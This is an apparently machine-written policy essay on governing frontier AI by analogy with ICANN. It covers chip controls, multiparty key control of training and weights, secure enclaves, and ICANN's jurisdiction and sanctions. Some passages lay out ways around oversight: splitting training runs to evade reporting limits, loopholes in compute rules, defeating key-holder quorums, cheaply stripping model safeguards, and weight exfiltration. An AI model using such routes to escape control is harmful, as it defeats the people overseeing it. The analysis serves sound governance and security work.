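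The size of the gap also depends on the task. Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and published comparisons with Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the French company Mistral's Large 4, and two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test (percent of tasks passed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
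|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Two of the open models beat both closed ones on the public coding test. On Amazon's private tasks, which it kept out of Ergo's training, the closed models were well ahead, though Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models. On the science test, all three open models were far behind. The open models are therefore already good at ordinary business software, but a custodian of the closed models would still be withholding help with hard scientific work that people could not get elsewhere.

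### What American companies already run

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the result of a seven-month inquiry. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

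A custodian watching sales or licences would have missed Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese AI models because, as IANS notes, neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

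Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. The 61 percent figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, since many users of closed models buy directly from the developers.

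The chairmen fear that dependence on Chinese models will give Beijing power over American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep running the copies they already have, but those would soon be outdated. Openness therefore depends on developers choosing to keep publishing new models.

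Opponents of central control also disagree about open weights. In 2025 Ball thought their benefits at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but he warned that this could change. By July 2026 he was working for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) quotes his warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Ball feared that open models would discourage investment at the frontier and leave the state to provide AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value, and recommended a mix of open and closed models.

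Governments can also choose not to review some models. The US government's review of AI risks leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The review therefore covers only models that a government could later switch off.

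### Chips as a possible root

Chips are much harder to copy than weights. In 2023 TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated advanced chipmaking. The most advanced production also needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why many researchers would start with compute. It is detectable because inspectors can find the data centres, quantifiable because they can estimate how many arithmetic operations the chips perform, and excludable because governments can restrict who buys the chips. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work, or measured how often monitoring of electricity use would mistake a climate simulation for AI training.

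Chips still matter, as Moonshot's experience shows. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. By releasing the weights, it could let other companies run the model on their own chips. Access to the weights does not give everyone the means to run a powerful model for millions of people, or to run thousands of copies at once on AI research, though it is much easier for a criminal to run the single copy they need.

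Smugglers also evade the chip controls. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an American prosecution over a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes argues that restrictions without a legal alternative push people towards suppliers that nobody inspects. Lawfare points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. Scarce chips therefore did not keep Chinese developers far behind, although the controls may still have slowed them.

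Chipmaking is still the layer of AI that most resembles the root, because almost everyone at the frontier depends on the same few suppliers. But people use ICANN's root because of network effects, while AI developers share chip factories because such factories are extremely hard to build. A second set would be very valuable to a country that could not buy from the first, and each refusal to sell gives that country another reason to build its own. Chips already sold also keep working, whereas a change to the root zone reaches resolvers within a day or two.

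### Training over the internet

Developers have usually trained large models in one place, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips train separately for a while and then share a compact update, which cuts the traffic a thousandfold or more.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between two kinds of training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, a developer joins several large data centres for one run, and inspectors can still find the buildings. In decentralised training, many participants lend chips over ordinary internet links, and no single operator can switch the run off. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way across continents. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. The researchers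 found it unclear whether decentralised training could keep up with frontier models, which are much larger.

A developer could also hide a training run by dividing it among cloud companies. The open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each, that training would go unreported under any limit above 10²² operations per job, unless the cloud companies compared their records.

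Ansari calls Mueller's view of AI as ordinary distributed computing the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep improving. Ansari cites estimates that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Even if work started immediately, this would take five and a half to eight years, and much of that decade would be over. Export controls and inspections of large data centres could begin sooner, so chips may serve as a partial root for several years, but it would be rash to build a permanent institution on them.

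### A few months' head start

A custodian that controlled only the most advanced models would know about a dangerous ability before most people could use it. In an example given by the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber skills, though a five-month gap is close to the other estimates.

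Five months is long enough to repair a lot of software if its maintainers get access to the closed model or a list of the flaws it finds. Even so, the warning can go unused. The committee cites reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Holding the frontier back for longer would be harder. If a custodian stopped the leading companies for a year, followers who were four to seven months behind and kept their pace would overtake them, and the most capable models would be outside the custodian's control. This assumes the followers can advance without the leaders. The committee says that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. If these developers rely heavily on this method,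 a custodian that kept a new model private would also slow their progress and extend its own head start.

The value of a head start also depends on the type of danger. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, but responding to a new pathogen that someone designed with a model's help would require vaccines, factories and clinics, and a few months' notice would probably be too short.

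## Whether control of an AI model can be split among key-holders

A custodian with a few months' head start can benefit from it only if nobody steals or misuses the model in the meantime. Supporters of split keys would guard against theft and misuse by requiring several people to agree before anyone could act. How well this works depends on what they want to lock. Ordinary encryption can lock a file of stored weights, but it is much harder to lock the chips that train a model, or a model that is answering questions.

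### Chips that wait for signatures

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) described chips that would perform a large training run only after all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. Belfield, one of the co-authors, built the idea into his own plan for controlling advanced chips. In his version, the chips stay idle until every party has approved the particular workload. He compares this to distributing a veto. It would also discourage smuggling, because a stolen chip would be useless without the signatures.

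A circuit design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari summarises, shows how a chip might enforce this. The maker scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block starts with an allowance of computation, which runs down as the chip works. To top it up, the block produces a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The block checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in the chip. If the allowance runs out, the block shuts off its logic and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

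Petrie and colleagues later proposed that a licence should need approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments. Their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put the controls in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case, and this processor would monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip. Under *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), enough named stakeholders acting together could also change the rules on chips already in use, and different changes could need approval from different stakeholders.

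The holders would have to watch that power closely, because an update could also change the rules for accepting later updates. A majority could vote to require fewer signatures next time, or to drop a member who kept refusing. Permanent keys like those in Petrie's circuit would prevent this, but then the holders could not replace a signatory who lost a key or changed sides. Giving the permanent key to an authority that could appoint new signatories would solve that problem, but it would make that authority the real custodian.

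Ansari's April 2026 review rates multiparty approval of training runs as speculative, the lowest of its four grades, and finds no prototype. It lists the unsettled questions: how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one does not respond, and how much delay the signatures would add.

The most awkward of these problems is a signatory that doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, a government can stop a run by doing nothing, and so can a hacker who cuts off the government's connection. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, anyone who wants the run approved only has to keep the objector offline until the deadline passes. Delay matters less before a run, because developers spend a long time planning anyway. But the largest runs take months, and licences that expired every few weeks would give the signatories several chances to stop a run, whether deliberately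 or by accident.

Engineers have a better idea of how to build a licence issued by a single authority. In one scheme, a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Intel already does something similar when it charges customers to switch on extra features of its processors. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think governments might want this kind of licensing if the risks grew. They also say that protecting the chips against physical tampering needs more research, particularly when the attacker may be a state. A government that wanted to remove the licence lock would have the chips in its own buildings and could take as long as it liked.

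Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners would have to hand over their chips for this, so retrofitting would do little to stop anyone already determined to cheat.

Developers could get around even a perfect lock on training. Ansari reports four loopholes that researchers have found in rules based on training compute. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer a large model's abilities into a new one, enlarge a model after its first training, or use more computing power when the model answers. Signatories who had approved only the original training run would have no say in any of these.

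Sastry and colleagues include multiparty control among the more dramatic proposals that would centralise AI development. Under such control, a company that can now train a model without asking anyone would need permission from every signatory. Sastry and colleagues also warn that remote off-switches can create security weaknesses.

### Locking the file

Control of stored weights is much easier to split. The developer can encrypt the file and divide the key among several holders, as MacAskill proposes doing with his nine founding countries. This method suits backups, weights in transit between data centres, and a model that the developer has decided not to use for now.

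The holders can even arrange for nobody to have the whole key at the start. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for a British company's AI chips in which several parties each contribute a secret random number. A protected part of the hardware combines these numbers into the key that encrypts the finished model. As long as one party is honest, nobody can have prepared the key in advance. All the parties must agree before the key is released. In the paper's example, one party supplies the model's code and two others supply training images.

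The difficulty comes when somebody wants to use the model. ICANN's signing key never has to leave its device, but current chips have to read a model's weights in unencrypted form to calculate each word of an answer. Once a decrypted copy is on a machine that an employee can copy from, the employee can take the weights without the key-holders' help, even if they have all destroyed their shares.

*CloakLM* (2026) points out that companies run finished models on rented chips and in shared data centres across many locations, and that the same weights stay in service through millions of requests. A thief therefore has many places to try and plenty of time, and the stolen copy will match the one that customers are using.

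A partial solution is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the research organisation RAND recommended this in 2024 in a list of 167 security measures for weights. The key-holders would release their shares only to a chip that had proved it was running software they had approved. The chip would prove this with a signature, made with a key that the manufacturer put into it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for two countries that want to test each other's models, in which only code that both had approved could run and neither would see the other's secrets.

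The holders would then depend on the chip's manufacturer. *CloakLM* reports that Nvidia has about 92 percent of the market for AI accelerators, so nine governments could each hold a share and still all rely on one Californian company. If that company could produce a false proof, or the American government could make it do so, neither would need any of the shares. Ansari also lists repeated attacks on Intel's version of the protected areas, and commercial designs generally don't promise to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

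The company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* puts the chip's speed at about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, roughly ten times that of an ordinary AI chip. Custodians could count such chips and lock them in a safe, and a thief would need a chip factory to copy one. But updating the model would require making new chips, and anyone who obtained a chip could run the model on it.

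### Arithmetic on shares

It is mathematically possible for the holders to run the model without ever putting it back together, which would avoid decrypting the weights. In the earlier example of secret sharing, Ana, Ben and Chloe held 8, 11 and 14, and any two of them could recover the secret 5. Suppose that 5 is one of the model's weights, and that they need to multiply it by 2, a number everyone knows. Each of them doubles their own share, which gives 16, 22 and 28. These lie on a line that starts at 10, the correct answer, and nobody has had to reveal a share.

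Multiplying is harder when both numbers are secret, as when the model multiplies a weight by a result from an earlier part of the model. Let the second secret be 2, shared along the line y = 2 + x, so that Ana holds 3, Ben 4 and Chloe 5. They each multiply their two shares and get 24, 44 and 70. These points fit y = 10 + 11x + 3x², which also starts at 10. But because this is a curve, finding the answer now takes all three people instead of two. Multiplying by one more secret would produce a curve that takes four points to determine, and there are only three people. So before going on, they have to exchange messages to turn the curve back into a line.

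A large language model does billions of multiplications for every token, in layers that run one after another. The holders can send the messages for many multiplications together, but each layer still has to wait for the results of the one before. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer takes ten exchanges, and each exchange between continents takes a tenth of a second. One token would then take 100 seconds, and an answer of 500 tokens nearly 14 hours, not counting the time for the arithmetic. Putting all the holders' machines in one building would shorten the wait, but the same police force could then seize them all.

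In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) reject cryptographic methods of this kind because they require a prohibitive amount of computing or communication at scale. Frontier models are far larger than the ones they tested, so for now nobody can expect to run one on secret shares at a useful speed.

### Cutting the model into pieces

An approach that needs less computation is to give each party part of the model itself. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, a 2018 paper by Miljan Martic, Jan Leike and other DeepMind researchers, examined how much training somebody with only some of the pieces would need to restore the model's performance. In its experiments, game-playing agents were harder to restore than image-recognition networks. The difficulty also depended less on how many parameters were missing than on the type and position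 of the layer they came from. Those networks were tiny by current standards, but the same question applies to any split model.

To counter an attacker who takes part under a series of false names and collects one piece of the model at a time, Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research keep changing the pieces. For example, one participant could multiply their results by 4 and the next could divide by 4 on receiving them, which leaves the model's answers the same. Half a minute later the two would switch to a different number. The real system uses large random matrices instead of a single number and builds them into the weights, so that a piece from one moment will not work with a piece from another.

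Changing the pieces every 30 seconds added only about 3 percent to the time the model took to answer, 0.1 percent to the data sent and 10 percent to the memory used. After 10,000 changes the models performed as well as before, provided the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights. An attacker who combined pieces from different moments still needed at least 60 percent of the computing power required to train the model from scratch. However, these models had only half a billion and one billion parameters, and Long and colleagues simulated all the participants on one machine. The security also depends on most participants being honest.

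They also have a commercial purpose, which is to let strangers train a model together and share the income from it without any of them taking a copy. The system therefore stores several copies of each piece, so that the model keeps working when participants leave, whether in protest or because their computers have broken down.

Keeping only one copy of each piece would give every holder a veto, but a single fault would then stop the model. A threshold of six out of nine holders is a possible middle option, but the developer would have to cut the model into 126 pieces and give each piece to four holders. Any six holders would then have the whole model between them, while any five would have 125 of the 126 pieces. Each holder would have 56 pieces, or 44 percent of the model.

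With Shamir's method, five of the six required shares reveal nothing about the secret. In this scheme, five dishonest holders would lack less than 1 percent of the model and could try to retrain the missing piece. The DeepMind results suggest that their chances of success would depend on which piece was missing. To make every piece hard to replace, the developer would have to know in advance which parts of the model matter most.

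Long and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a model has another drawback, because it keeps out inspectors as well as thieves. Nobody could examine the full weights for hidden behaviour or easily shut the model down, which might appeal to people running a harmful service.

### A vault with a processor inside

The closest equivalent to ICANN's signing module would be a device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It would take in questions and return answers, but the weights would never leave it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) calls this a secure weight module. Leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among the security projects they considered.

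ICANN's modules contain fairly simple circuits for cryptography. A secure weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI chip inside a case that could resist attack by a well-funded state. In the proposed design, the weights sit in memory that can be written only once, and fixed pathways keep them separate from the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming to lose less than 10 percent of speed, and think the complete device is probably several years from production.

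They leave open who would create, hold and replace the keys, but say that people need to decide this early because it affects policy. The job could go to a group, with a quorum of perhaps six out of nine holders needed to activate the modules, much as three volunteers' cards activate ICANN's.

Even a perfect module would let a model's answers reveal something about the model, and somebody who collects enough answers can train an imitation. ICANN doesn't have this problem, because cryptographers have spent decades making sure that signatures don't reveal the key that made them. Developers could make the answers less detailed, add random noise or look for suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

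The key-holders would also control only whether the module was on. While it was on, a criminal with permission to send it questions could misuse the model without stealing the weights.

### What the SL5 draft would require

The need to stop spies on their own staff gives AI companies a more immediate reason to split access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for the highest of RAND's five security levels. The rules are meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public and spend up to $1 billion. No company had reached even the third level when Belfield wrote in 2024. The task force behind the draft, which consulted security staff from the leading AI companies, wants to make the fifth level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

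Under the draft, two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest internal clearance. A company can enforce this by dividing a cryptographic key between the two people or by using software that waits for both approvals. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms where the protected systems are.

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and cut off from outside networks. Only tested and signed code can run there, and engineers cannot enter commands interactively.

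One clever safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. Ordinary text would pass through easily, but a thief using the whole connection would need about 231 days to copy the model. The limit slows the theft even if nobody notices it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft does not yet set a figure for the limit.

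Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, these controls offer little protection from the organisation itself. The company's own chief security officer can certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such private certification means much. A regulator could use most of the same controls but require one of the two approvals to come from a group of outside key-holders. The company would probably object to the delay, but it would not have to redesign the enclave.

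### Nine holders, six needed

Suppose nine people hold shares of a key and any six can use it. If each is independently unavailable 10 percent of the time, four or more will be missing about 0.8 percent of the time, and the remaining holders won't be able to use the key. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least six are corrupt is about 0.006 percent, or one in 15,600.

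These odds are good, which makes a threshold in the middle attractive. If all nine key-holders had to sign, as in Belfield's version for training runs, at least one would be missing 61 percent of the time.

The results depend heavily on the 10 percent chance of corruption for each holder, which is a guess. If the chance were 20 percent, the risk of six corrupt holders would rise almost fiftyfold, to 0.3 percent. The results depend even more on the holders being independent. Suppose the nine holders are governments, and four of them always follow a fifth because they rely on it for defence. If the fifth government decides to misuse the key, it controls five shares and needs only one more. The chance that at least one of the four holders outside this group is corrupt is 34 percent. Multiplying that by the 10 percent chance that the leading government is corrupt gives 3.4 percent, more than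 500 times the original figure.

| Arrangement | Holders cannot act (each unavailable 10% of the time) | Corrupt holders can act (each corrupt with 10% probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 9, all independent | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Any 6 of 9, all independent | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| All 9, all independent | 61% | One in a billion |
| Any 6 of 9, with five acting as one | 10% | 3.4% |

The bloc of five also makes it easier to block the key's use. When its leader stays away, only four holders are left, too few to use the key, so the chance of a blockage rises from 0.8 to 10 percent. If a sixth government joined, the bloc's leader could use the key without asking anyone else.

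This is a realistic worry. Belfield considered whether America's allies could set up an AI project without it, and noted that those in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China. He doubted that they could defend themselves if the United States threatened to withdraw its protection, or that Britain or France would step in. Japan and South Korea would be two of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, and several of the others also depend on American protection to some degree. These countries might well refuse a request they considered reckless, but it would be rash to assume that each would decide independently of the others.

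Holders can also fail together for non-political reasons. If all nine keep their shares in the same brand of device, one flaw exposes all nine. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar risk by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. Key-holders could also use equipment from different suppliers, and whoever appoints them could choose people with different employers, governments and sources of income. That would bring the real odds closer to the calculated ones, although an attacker would still look for the six who were easiest to bribe or threaten.

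### Which decisions can wait for a quorum

No quorum of key-holders can approve an AI model's answers individually. ICANN's key-holders meet about four times a year, while a popular model answers questions every second. A committee that spent one minute on each of the 80,000 or so exchanges that Airbnb's models help with every day would need nearly eight weeks of nonstop work to review a single day's exchanges.

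Frontier training runs start rarely enough for a quorum of key-holders to approve each one. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two such runs a year. That would mean 5 to 20 requests a year, and a delay of a few days would matter little to a run that lasts months. But if the quorum also had to approve every improvement after the initial run, it would soon either hold up the work or stop reading the requests.

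Publishing a model's weights is an even better candidate, because nobody can recall the copies if a quorum wrongly approves a release, whereas wrongly delaying one for a month only sets the developer back a month. Moving the weights to a new data centre is similar, because each new site is another place where they could be stolen, though the move is less final.

For everyday use, the holders could approve rules instead of individual answers. They might sign the software that runs in an enclave, including its filters and its limits on who can use the model, and leave staff to operate it until the next version. They would then have more influence than ICANN's volunteers have over the root zone, because they would approve the conditions of use as well as the key. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to leak data by combining operations that are each approved and harmless.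 An approved model can also help one user repair a program and another attack it.

Stopping a model in an emergency calls for a lower threshold. Waiting for six people to agree could be disastrous if the model were helping with an attack, so the holders might let any three of the nine switch it off. If each holder had the same 10 percent chance of being corrupt, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least three were, and they could shut the model down for bad reasons. That risk may be acceptable for a model still in the laboratory, but a hospital that used the model to treat patients would want a higher threshold or a second model ready to take over.

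## Whether a government that lets go really loses its hold

A quorum of key-holders gives little protection if one government can pressure most of them. A custodian subject to one government's laws, as ICANN is, has a similar weakness. In October 2016 the United States stopped approving changes to the root zone, but ICANN, Verisign and both sites where ICANN uses its signing key stayed in the country.

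Washington still lost some leverage in the handover. As long as ICANN needed its contract renewed, American officials could make demands. Pérez Fernández (2023) gives two examples in *Restraining ICANN*. In 2006 the government forced ICANN to renew Verisign's contract for .com, which undermined ICANN's own renewal process. In 2012 it made ICANN run extensive background checks on applicants for new top-level domains. ICANN's contract with the government has since ended, so officials can no longer threaten to withhold it. They can still use the laws that apply to any American company and a separate agreement with Verisign.

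### A Californian corporation

ICANN filed new articles of incorporation on 3 October 2016, the Monday after its contract expired. They still identify it as a Californian corporation, according to BTW Media's *The jurisdiction project that could not move the corporation*. During the negotiations, officials in Argentina and Iran had suggested moving its headquarters abroad, and a group of mostly Indian civil-society associations had proposed breaking it up and spreading the parts over several countries. NTIA insisted that it stay. A later review by ICANN's community dealt with sanctions and the choice of law in ICANN's contracts, but left the headquarters in place.

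ICANN is incorporated in California. This does not oblige it to take instructions from federal officials, but Congress can pass laws that bind it, and California's attorney general, who supervises charities there, intervened over the proposed sale of the .org registry in 2020. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor writing on CircleID, points out that no treaty gives other countries a right to take part in running the root. If Congress ordered ICANN to remove a country's domain, that country could protest or stop using ICANN's root but would have no treaty to enforce.

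### The attempt to seize Iran's domain

American courts came close to testing this in June 2014, when victims of terrorist attacks and their families tried to seize the domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea (.ir, .sy and .kp). The plaintiffs had won judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars against the three countries. To collect, they wanted ICANN to transfer management of the domains to them so they could sell or license the right to run them.

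A district judge ruled that, under local law, the domains were not the kind of property creditors could seize. On 2 August 2016, two months before the handover, the appeals court also refused the seizure, but on different grounds. Judge Henderson (2016), in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, assumed without deciding that the domains were property and that the three governments had a share in them. Federal law let the court protect third parties, and it saw no way to pay the creditors without harming those parties.

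After a transfer, the root would have sent everyone looking up an .ir address to the creditors' servers. But the records of which names exist under .ir are on servers in Iran, and the court could not make anyone there hand them over. A person trying to visit example.ir would have got no answer until the site's owner registered again with the new operator. Iran could then have ordered its internet providers to ignore the root and keep using the old servers, and countries that trade with Iran might have done the same. The same address could then have led to different sites in different countries, which is the split root that engineers had warned about in 2000.

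The US government took ICANN's side. Its lawyers told the court that the result would be "devastating for ICANN" and could prompt people around the world to abandon it.

ICANN won, but the decision gives it only limited protection. The court left open whether a country's domain is property, and it based its refusal on the damage this particular seizure would do. When the US government gave up its supervision of ICANN, it also weakened one of ICANN's other defences against court orders. ICANN had argued that it could not transfer a domain on its own, which was true when the Commerce Department had to authorise the change. The court also thought that the government might have to be a party to the case. Today ICANN confirms changes itself and Verisign must process them, so a judge who wanted to move a domain could order ICANN to do it.

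Other cases will follow. Law360's *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly* reports a suit in which consumers have asked a federal court in California to find that Verisign monopolised .com with the help of a financial arrangement with ICANN.

### Sanctions licences

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps lists of people, companies and governments that Americans may not do business with. An American who knowingly breaks its rules risks a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation.

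ICANN signs contracts with the companies that run generic top-level domains, such as .com, and accredits the registrars that sell names in them. It needs OFAC's permission to contract with or accredit a company from a sanctioned country. It has no such contracts with the managers of country domains, so it can keep .ir in the root zone despite sanctions on Iran.

OFAC has issued general licences for this work for only two countries, Venezuela in 2019 and Russia in 2022. For other sanctioned countries, ICANN has to apply case by case. It used to tell would-be registrars that it had no obligation to apply, but since February 2022 it has committed to seeking a licence, while warning that OFAC may refuse. ICANN keeps its applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has made or how many succeeded. Pérez Fernández found no accredited registrars listed in Iran, Cuba, Syria or North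 Korea, though the lists are incomplete.

Companies outside the United States often follow American sanctions too. Registrars in Slovakia, Canada and Turkey state in their terms that they will not serve anyone on OFAC's lists, and so do the managers of the domains for Honduras, Guernsey and Jersey. Some may have copied an American company's contract without much thought. Others probably fear secondary sanctions, which let Washington bar foreigners from American markets, or from using dollars, for dealing with its targets.

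The US government can take down a website whose name ends in .com, .net or .org without ICANN's help, because American organisations run those domains. In 2020 and 2021 it seized about 120 names that belonged to Iranians or Iraqis, on the grounds that they had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards or Hezbollah. Pérez Fernández notes that some belonged to media outlets and bloggers with little connection to either. The government had seized more than 700 names in 2013, when NTIA still approved root zone changes, and the handover did not affect this power.

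ICANN could escape OFAC's direct orders by moving abroad, but its new host could impose sanctions of its own, as even Switzerland and Ireland do. If ICANN were placed under the United Nations, sanctions would depend on the Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a decision. ICANN could also ask for partial immunity under a 1945 American law on international organisations, but its independence from the American government would then depend on that government granting the immunity.

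### The agreement over .com

Verisign publishes the root zone and also runs .com. An ICANN board briefing (2024) describes .com as unique among generic domains because its operator also has an agreement with the US government. This Cooperative Agreement once covered the root zone too, but the two sides removed that part in 2016, according to Domain Name Wire.

The government has used its remaining influence mainly on prices. In 2018 the Trump administration dropped an earlier price freeze and got Verisign to promise to run .com in a "content neutral manner", according to NTIA (2018). By 2024 NTIA wanted lower prices, but it said that months of talks had failed and that it could not change the agreement without Verisign's consent. The agreement renewed automatically that November with the old price limits. Domain Incite reported that Verisign could raise prices again only in the last four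 years of the new term, which ends in November 2030. The wholesale fee for a year's registration rose from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, according to Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026).

This gives the government much less power than it had over the root. It can hold Verisign to an existing price limit, but it could not get a lower limit even when it thought the public would benefit.

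### The key sites and the root servers

The government could also refuse entry to the foreign volunteers who help activate the signing key, or seize the equipment in El Segundo and Culpeper. So far it seems to have done neither. In a comment on CircleID, former ICANN director Karl Auerbach expects other countries to notice that many root server operators are American companies or government agencies, and to see this as continued American control.

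A government that seized the key could sign a false root zone and have its own agencies' servers serve it. But the genuine zone is public, and operators in Sweden and Japan also serve copies of it, so people would soon notice. Resolver operators could then stop trusting the key. The US government could probably do this only once, and few countries would rely on an American root afterwards.

### Russia's domains and Russia's banks

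Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains .ru and .рф, along with .su, which dates from the Soviet Union. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of websites in those domains and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that these measures would stop propaganda and help people find reliable information elsewhere. McCarthy (2022) estimates in *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* that they would have blocked about 5 million sites.

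ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and worked to keep the internet from being politicised, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space*. In its *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022), ICANN said it has only a limited role in country domains and cannot act alone against a country.

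Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, made a different decision that month. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories use it, and about 2,400 of them own it. On 1 March the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) banned financial messaging services for seven Russian banks, including VTB and Bank Rossiya, and for any Russian company more than half owned by one of them. Swift disconnected them on 12 March, the day the ban took effect. Swift (2022) cut off three Belarusian entities eight days later and more institutions in June, while still calling itself a "politically neutral cooperative".

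### Why one refused and the other complied

Like the root zone's custodian, Swift says that it is neutral and has no authority to make sanctions decisions. But when the EU decided on sanctions, Swift had to comply because it was subject to EU law.

Nobody gave ICANN a similar order. Ukraine could only ask, because it had no legal power over a Californian corporation. The United States did have that power, but it issued the general licence that let ICANN keep contracting with Russian companies. That April it also joined 60 partners in a declaration supporting an open, global internet and the bodies that run it, including ICANN. So ICANN was refusing a foreign government's request, and its own government was apparently content with that. Mueller cites the refusal as proof of ICANN's neutrality. It does show that ICANN won't punish a country merely because much of the world wants it to, but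 it is weak evidence of what ICANN would do if Congress ordered it to remove .ru.

The harm to other users probably explains why the two home governments behaved differently. The EU could disconnect seven Russian banks and leave all other banks connected. ICANN would have had to remove all of .ru, including the websites of opposition groups, hospitals and shops. Russia could then have told its internet providers to use a different root, as the American court feared Iran would.

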